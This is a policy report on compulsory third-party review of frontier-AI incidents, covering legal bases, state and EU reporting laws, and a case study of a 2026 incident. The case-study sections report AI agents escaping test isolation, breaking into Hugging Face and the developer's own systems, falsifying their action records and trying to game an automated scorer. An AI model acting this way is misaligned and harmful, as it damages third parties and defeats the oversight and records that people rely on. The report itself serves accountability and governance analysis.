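# Compulsory outside review of incidents at frontier AI developers and its legal basis

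## What is third-party incident review, and what could make it compulsory?

Third-party incident review is an investigation by outsiders into why an AI company's system caused harm, escaped control or came close to doing either. The companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue or spending. In US aviation, a federal board investigates accidents without needing the airline's consent. Frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to admit investigators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. At OpenAI's invitation, three outside researchers then worked on its premises for six days, according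 to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms. To make review compulsory, the law would have to require it whether or not the developer agrees.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its developer's control, or in which someone steals it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident, and each statute sets its own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the definitions in use into two groups. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, counts only events that led to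 harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise uses one term for harm events and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different test. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger, and an incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The developer would then know in advance what to watch for. However, the developer would also write the claims, and vague claims are hard to weaken. Ortega limits the scheme to publicly deployed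 systems, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

The definition of an incident determines which events trigger any later duty. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, favors leaving most near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad triggers make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. GovAI, an AI policy research center, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, including those in training, testing and internal use.

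Reporting and review can have different thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such events but investigate only the most serious in depth. A full investigation may take weeks or months, so it seems unavoidable that only some incidents will get one.

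### Report, audit and review

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, tests a new agent overnight. The agent finds a password in an old file, logs in to a supplier's server and copies some customer records. An engineer notices in the morning and stops the test, and nobody misuses the records. Under a definition of "incident" that requires harm, this may be only a near miss. An incident report, an audit and an incident review would each deal with it differently.

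| | Incident report | Audit | Incident review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Larkfield discovers the break-in | A date in the audit schedule | The break-in itself, if serious enough |
| Author | Larkfield's own staff | An outside auditor | Outside investigators |
| Access | The authority sees what Larkfield chooses or has to include | Policies, controls and records that bear on compliance | The logs, model version, training records and staff connected with that night |
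| Output | A notice of what happened and what Larkfield did about it | An opinion on whether Larkfield follows its rules | An account of the causes, with recommendations |

The audit might establish that Larkfield forbids passwords in shared files and that its staff mostly comply, but it would not explain why the agent used the password it found. In practice, audits and incident reviews can overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information, and proposes adding reviews after serious incidents to the scheduled work. Incident response, which is separate from both, is the developer's own effort to contain the damage and recover. Consultants may help find the cause at that stage, but they work for the developer.

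### The powers a reviewer needs

To find out why Larkfield's agent used the password, reviewers would need the power to have logs and model versions preserved, obtain documents, conduct interviews, access the model and its training environment, set the scope of the inquiry, and control publication.

A review starts with preserving evidence, because much of it is short-lived. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists evidence an investigator might collect, including training data, weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), server logs, records of an agent's tool use, and the contents of chip memory. Weights can be stored on disk for years, but chip memory may hold its contents only for the length of a run. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that text planted to manipulate an agent may also disappear once the agent has acted, and calls for tamper-resistant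 records of changes to an agent's stored memory.

Companies' data retention policies also limit the evidence available to investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If a duty to preserve records began only when an investigator first wrote to the company, the records would often already be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs by default for an initial period and keep them longer if an investigation follows.

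Logs show what an agent did but may not show what made it likely to do so. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the company's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI's explanation, which Ezell and colleagues cite, was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An outsider would need the change logs and training documents to test such an explanation. Sidhu and colleagues would add organizational records of who approved what, which safeguards the company had documented, and which risks it had assumed. Interviews cover what nobody wrote down, but an employee may say less with a manager in the room. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

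Reviewers with access to the model can test an explanation by experiment. Black-box access lets an investigator see only inputs, outputs, timing and outward behavior, while white-box access lets them examine the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* observes that a firm deploying another company's model can hand over its own logs but not the model. A review confined to that firm could therefore stall. METR's list, as The Decoder reports it, includes running every model involved, reproducing the behavior in similar situations, reading complete transcripts and searching the training data for similar conduct. The most thorough version of such a review would remove parts of the training data and measure how behavior changes. At Larkfield, reviewers would rerun the test with the same model version and check whether training had rewarded the agent for using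 passwords it came across.

A cooperative developer can still steer the result of a review through its scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. If Larkfield limits its reviewers to the night of the break-in, they cannot learn whether the agent had done the same thing in training three months earlier.

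Publication terms vary a good deal, even between reviews of the same document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. This right to disclose is valuable because readers who know about a gap can discount the conclusions, whereas a veto may keep them from learning that the reviewers reached any.

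### License, registration and condition of practice

A license is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority that grants a license can attach conditions to it and can withdraw it. Registration only requires a firm to give its name and details to an authority, which gains no power to refuse permission. A condition of practice is a duty that a person or firm must keep meeting to be allowed to continue a licensed activity. For instance, physicians in most US states must complete continuing education to keep their licenses.

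The United States does not require a license to train frontier models. If it did, it could make cooperation with incident reviews a condition of holding the license. If developers only had to register, an authority would know whom to contact after an incident, but it would have no license to revoke if a developer declined to answer.

### Four possible sources of the duty

A **license condition** binds the firms that hold the license. To be allowed to train frontier models, Larkfield would have to agree to admit investigators after a serious incident. If it refused to admit them, the licensing authority could fine it where the law allowed, or suspend or revoke its license, which would make further training unlawful. An authority may hesitate to impose a penalty as severe as suspension or revocation on a company whose models thousands of businesses use. Revoking the license also would not,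 by itself, give investigators the logs on Larkfield's servers.

Under **implied consent**, the law treats certain conduct as agreement. US state laws, for example, treat people who drive on public roads as having agreed to a breath test if police lawfully arrest them for drunk driving, and a driver who refuses typically loses their license for a time. By the same reasoning, a law could treat Larkfield as having agreed to inspection by taking a license or simply by training a frontier model. If Larkfield refused an inspection, the state could impose the penalty for refusal or argue in court that the earlier consent made a warrant unnecessary. Larkfield could object that it never actually agreed, and a court may doubt consent that the company could avoid giving only by leaving the business.

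A **statute** binds every firm that meets its definition, even if the firm has never asked for permission to do anything. The legislature can set fines for refusal and let an agency issue an administrative subpoena, which is an order to produce documents or testimony. Larkfield could challenge the subpoena, but if a court upheld it and ordered compliance, further refusal would be contempt of court. Enforcing a subpoena can produce the evidence itself, which taking away a license does not. Ortega's proposal takes the statutory route. It would give an agency legal authority to obtain documents and model access to investigate an incident's cause, and the agency could then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

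A **contract** binds only those who sign it, and nothing obliges Larkfield to sign one. If it did, the other party might be a government customer, an insurer, a cloud provider or the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues, for example, recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing. If Larkfield then refused a review, it would breach the contract, and the other party could claim damages or end the contract. A court might sometimes order Larkfield to comply. But the other party must want to enforce the clause, and a customer that depends on Larkfield's model may prefer not to. The supplier whose records the agent copied usually could not enforce a contract it had not signed.

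### Who conducts the review

The source of the duty determines why a developer must cooperate. The reviewer's legal status affects which limits apply to the inquiry, because the US Constitution's protections against searches and compelled testimony restrict the government but generally not private parties.

A government investigator works for a public agency and can have powers that no private firm has on its own, such as the power to issue subpoenas. Constitutional limits apply fully to government investigators. One of Ortega's models is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents.

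A private reviewer acts under public authority when a statute or a regulator gives it its role. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have government license private assessors called independent verification organizations. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce, who would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. When government compels a company to admit such a reviewer, a court may treat the reviewer's search as a government search. The company can also object that the legislature has given public power to a private body.

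A private reviewer whom the developer hires, or invites in without a fee, has only the access the developer grants. Constitutional limits on searches are seldom an issue, since the developer has agreed to the review. If the developer's lawyers engage the reviewer, the developer may claim that legal privilege protects the findings from disclosure.

### Arguments for and against compulsion

The case for compulsory review rests on developers' control of the evidence. They have the logs and the models, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that they also have much of the technical expertise. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Consistent with this, Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had negotiated for significant control over what outside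 reviewers could publish.

The objections to compulsory review concern engineers' time, security and candor. A months-long investigation occupies engineers who would otherwise be repairing the fault. Some of the evidence would also be dangerous if malicious actors obtained it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this risk, along with commercial sensitivity, as a reason for not publishing everything. The danger of misuse is a better argument for vetted reviewers and secure premises than for having no review. Not all developers are opposed, since OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside safety reviews, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

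The objection that compulsory review would discourage candor is harder to answer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties or lawsuits, and Larkfield's engineers might well write less down if they expected an investigator to read it. GovAI recommends trials of a safe harbor, a rule that protects a developer from specified penalties if it reports or cooperates. Such a rule would ease the fear of regulators but do little about lawsuits from people harmed by the incident, unless the legislature extended the protection to those lawsuits at the victims' expense.

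## What happened when developers chose their own reviewers in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, study how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. The reviewers published a detailed account within a month and openly stated how much of the incident was outside the scope of their review. Their work is probably the fullest test so far of review by invitation.

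### The break-in and the agreement to review it

Starting July 7, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, with the models' usual safeguards reduced. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that ran from July 11 to July 13. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in without help, and that OpenAI didn't trace it to its own tests until days later.

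The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed its part on July 21, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. IAPS, a think tank, noted in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that what policymakers and the public learned depended on voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face also lacked information, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, resorted to asking OpenAI on social media for the records of what the agents had done, as Ticong (2026) reported on July 27 in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*.

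Two days later OpenAI agreed to a review by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and by Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had recently proposed for any such inquiry: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehavior.

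The Decoder reported that METR had also wanted investigators to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The agreement excluded both, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The reviewers could therefore describe what the agents did and were trying to achieve, but they had no mandate to find out why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

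### What the reviewers could see and publish

The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for each set of data. They received the messages the agents had exchanged and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The reviewers could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not test their explanations by experiment. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. An investigator with legal powers might have asked for supervised access to the encrypted copy.

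METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The three reviewers needed the models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too many to read themselves in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the released OpenAI model behind the other 5% or so of the attacking agents, for most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it made errors they did not catch for some time, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and could have deliberately misled them without their noticing. Official investigators would face the same volume of material, but would presumably have more than six days to check the model's work.

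OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. In return, the reviewers, METR and Redwood, were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. They opened the report by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they had marked. The marked removals include some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. Readers have to trust the reviewers that the missing material would not change the conclusions, but this assurance has some value because the reviewers had seen that material.

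### How the account changed over three visits

OpenAI first planned a single visit, from the evening of July 29 to July 31. The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and asked for more. OpenAI provided about 200 more during the visit, and the full set of messages late on the last day. In their first draft, the reviewers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the material was.

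On August 3 the reviewers sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. During a second visit, on August 5 and 6, the reviewers tested how large the gaps were by drawing 100 messages at random. They identified 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack and could trace only three of those to an agent in their files. OpenAI's staff repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the files held about 30% of the relevant activity. The company then assembled a much larger set, using a simple search instead of its earlier selection, and invited the reviewers back for August 15 and 16. The reviewers estimated that the final collection covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

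The reviewers had taken "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, the extra data showed that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of work assignments to others. The reviewers also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, which affected about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests. A report written after the two days OpenAI originally offered would have missed one of the main organizers and overstated the transcripts' reliability.

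### What they found

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as set. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the scoring program, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

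The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their assignment. A few hesitated on ethical grounds, and one declined to take part. But of 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, and the reviewers found none that tried to notify a human.

The published detail also lets readers correct secondhand accounts. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* said the agents had hidden their behavior from OpenAI's human workers. But Wijk and colleagues had found that whenever they saw agents reason about altering their records, the target was the automated scorer, and that agents only rarely seemed to want to evade people. The distinction matters for designing safeguards because cheating on a test and hiding from supervisors call for different responses.

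### What lay outside the review

The agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that intrusion continued after July 13, the last day the review covered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems and reached credentials for several internal systems. None of this was in scope for METR and Redwood.

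The exclusion also weakened the review of what was in scope. By July 19, agents had obtained permissions that probably let them edit or delete messages on the board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered anything important, but they had no transcripts from the intervening days to check this.

OpenAI set the review period to begin on June 26, the day it says a model first gained administrator access to an internal tool. The reviewers had no mandate to confirm that account. OpenAI said at a security conference in August that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and several of its researchers told the reviewers the same.

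On September 4, nine days after the review appeared, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published evidence of one such board. Fortune (2026) reported that month that agents had spent about two months trading tips on cheating and hacking through a largely dormant German programming wiki, making more than 15,000 edits. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The company would not say whether the agents were its own or when it had learned of them, according to UNN's *OpenAI AI agents continue to escape onto the internet*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch.

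The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, arguing that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack and kept it out of the review. Part of his evidence is visits to the site from OpenAI network addresses just before the activity stopped. These visits suggest that somebody at the company knew, but they do not prove that OpenAI chose the dates to hide the wiki. Either way, the reviewers' brief did not cover the earlier boards or whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern.

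After the wiki report, Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, called for more independent analysis after incidents and more outside access generally, UNN reported. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in The Guardian that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", as quoted by Common Dreams. They want a federal investigative body with power to compel evidence. Their description also fits the security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI engaged as an adviser to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

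### Model behavior and management decisions

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism, about the subject of the review. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, they object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" at all. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that such language makes an ordinary failure of safeguards look novel and mysterious. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behavior risk building the company's defense, and would themselves start with the test environment and the people who ran it.

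To show what such an inquiry would examine, they assembled a chronology from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not shut the agents down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which researchers traced to a test | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
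| July 5 | An alert revealed that agents had administrator-level control of an internal system | Applied partial fixes, then resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 20 | OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face | Shut down the research models on July 23 and stopped training and inference on July 25 |
| July 29 | OpenAI found one last model version still running | Agreed the terms of the outside review the same day |

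None of the seven questions covered why OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, four days before the attack began. Resuming them was arguably the most important decision in the episode, and the public knows about it only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to verify it. Nguyen and colleagues are therefore right about the scope of the review.

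They are less convincing if they mean that studying the agents' behavior distracts from responsibility. The finding that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat points to human choices, such as which tasks to set and how closely to watch the results. Behavioral evidence also helps establish what managers could have known. Nguyen and colleagues link the 1,200 agents and their 70,000 messages to the June 27 alert, but Wijk and colleagues date that message board to July 8. Staff who let the test continue in June saw an earlier and perhaps much smaller problem. Whether their decision was reasonable depends partly on how much smaller the problem was, which nobody outside OpenAI has examined.

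According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. If so, a full inquiry would need to examine both the model and the management, and to hear from employees. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI has since fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, an invited reviewer can question current staff only with their employer's agreement.

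### Incidents that nobody outside knows about

OpenAI could hardly have kept the July incident quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced it. In other cases, no outside party knows about the incident, or one finds out late. The Australian government learned of the access to a Medicare portal only months afterward. During those months it could not have asked for a review or used a legal power to order one. A duty to submit to review therefore requires a duty to report incidents.

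In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, and Trajectory Labs both published reports that no rule required. This counts against the idea that only compulsion produces disclosure. But it is weak evidence about a company that expects to lose customers or be sued if it discloses, since organizations that volunteer probably have less to lose.

### How far the invitation worked

The main arguments for OpenAI's approach are speed and cooperation. The outside report came out four weeks after the agreement. Fortune (2026) put it at 91 pages, compared with 37 for the company's own report, published the same day. Five weeks later, METR's president testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). OpenAI's staff answered questions during a crisis, raised the limits on how fast the reviewers could process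 data, and helped to show that their own first selection of transcripts was inadequate. Reviewers with a subpoena can get documents but are unlikely to get this kind of help.

All of this was still at OpenAI's discretion, however. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgment calls in the drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Any reviewer faces this pressure when the company under review decides whether to invite outsiders again, but investigators with a legal mandate would not, because they would not need an invitation.

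Most of the public record also depends on OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues trace nearly everything known about the incident to four sources: OpenAI's report, a conference talk by its security researchers, the METR and Redwood review, and a post by Hugging Face. Only the Hugging Face post did not require OpenAI's cooperation. The official inquiries that have since opened may add to these sources.

A future review might have less evidence to work with, even if the company cooperates. METR and Redwood relied heavily on reasoning that the agents wrote in readable text. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. Six days later, a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited safety researchers' warnings that the changes could make the same kind of investigation harder. OpenAI had relied on some of those researchers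 for the Hugging Face review. A legal right to see a developer's records would not solve this problem unless the law also set requirements for their contents.

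## What must a developer do after an incident under the laws now in force?

The main laws on frontier AI incidents are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. The California and EU laws already apply, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. All four require developers to report certain incidents to an authority. The reporting rules in the three state laws give nobody outside the company a right to investigate an incident. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and appoint experts to evaluate a model, but the Commission is not required to do either. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, although bills are pending.

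### Who must report what, and to whom

The state laws share a template. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of reportable incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list the same four. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this version moved closer to California's law and adopted some of its key definitions.

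In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and a Code of Practice describes how a developer can meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines, as Meta did, must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

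| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Those with a model on the EU market trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless exempted |
| Reportable incident | Death or injury from unauthorized access to weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
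| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office, part of the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
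| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Outside investigation | None | None in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules; yearly compliance audit | Commission may evaluate the model or appoint experts to do it |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

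The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

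The state laws and the EU's differ widely on the theft of model weights. In the three states, a developer must report the theft itself only if it results in death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. Signatories of the EU Code must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

New York and Illinois both set higher fines for repeat violations, according to BillTrack50's bill summary and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk reports that only the attorney general can seek penalties in Illinois, while New York divides enforcement between the attorney general and the new office. Large developers in New York must also file disclosure statements and pay assessments toward the office's costs, which resembles registration with a fee. The office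 can also make rules, but nobody has yet tested how far it could move toward investigating incidents without new legislation.

California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the attorney general can seek a fine only from a large one. A company that spends heavily on training and earns little would face no fine for failing to report. The maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million, two and a half times the value of the free model use that OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood reviewers.

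### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Most of the definition requires actual harm. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped the company's control, which matches the Act's description of how a catastrophe might happen. But no public information suggests that the attack injured anyone or caused damage approaching $1 billion. Loss of control alone is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so Hugging Face's losses from the break-in would not count. Under the same rule, Larkfield would not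 have to report that its agent had copied customer records.

The exception is a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, as long as the behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym tests hacking skill, not whether a model will deceive its developer, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

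The other conditions support Cal OES better. METR and Redwood found that agents that gave a reason for falsifying their records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. It is arguable whether deceiving a scoring program amounts to deceiving the developer, and whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide both points. Snow gave his view 16 days before METR and Redwood published this evidence, and SB 53 gave his office no power to obtain the underlying records.

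Legislators chose the narrow threshold when they amended SB 53. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Earlier amendments, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required annual third-party audits, but the signed law does not. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual audits.

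Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That is plausible, since SB 1047 defined an incident by increased risk of critical harm and included a model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

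New York and Illinois use the same definition as California but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred. If their laws had applied in July, OpenAI could have made the same argument there as in California, and the shorter deadline would have made no difference.

### What happens after a report

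If the server Larkfield's agent entered had also controlled hospital equipment, and the intrusion had injured a patient, Larkfield would have to report the incident to Cal OES. The report would give the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Larkfield would not have to explain the cause, hand over logs or preserve the version of the model involved. If it learned more later, it could amend the report but would not have to.

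Cal OES must review the report and may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. The Legislature gave Cal OES no power to question Larkfield's staff or demand records. The public would not see the report, because the Act exempts it from the state's public records law. From 2027 Cal OES must publish yearly summaries, but these will be anonymized and aggregated, so other developers would learn little about why Larkfield's agent acted as it did.

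Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could notify the state directly. Cal OES may review such a report but does not have to. The victim would know only what had happened on its own systems.

Observers disagree about how much SB 53 lets the state check. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes the approach more favorably, as one that trusts companies to manage and disclose risks while empowering government to verify their claims. On incidents, the law's text supports ARI, because the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report but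 first has to find out that something happened. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California must make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing of the Assembly committee she chairs that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

SB 53 contains one indirect way to make an outside review binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must comply with it, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. If Larkfield promised in its framework to have every serious escape independently reviewed, refusing a review would break California law. But Larkfield writes the framework and can remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

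### Annual audits in Illinois and California's laws on assessors

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, every large developer must do so each year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

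In some respects this is more access than METR and Redwood had. But the developer still chooses the auditor, can require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. It also redacts the report before publishing it and sends officials the redacted version.

The audit could cover an incident only indirectly. The Illinois General Assembly limited it to the part of the Act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related statements. The duty to report incidents is in a separate part, so the auditor is not formally required to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. If Larkfield had promised in its framework to investigate security breaches, the auditor could check whether it did so after the agent copied the records. That check might happen as much as a year later, and the auditor would need to establish only whether Larkfield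 had followed its procedure, not whether its investigation had reached the right explanation.

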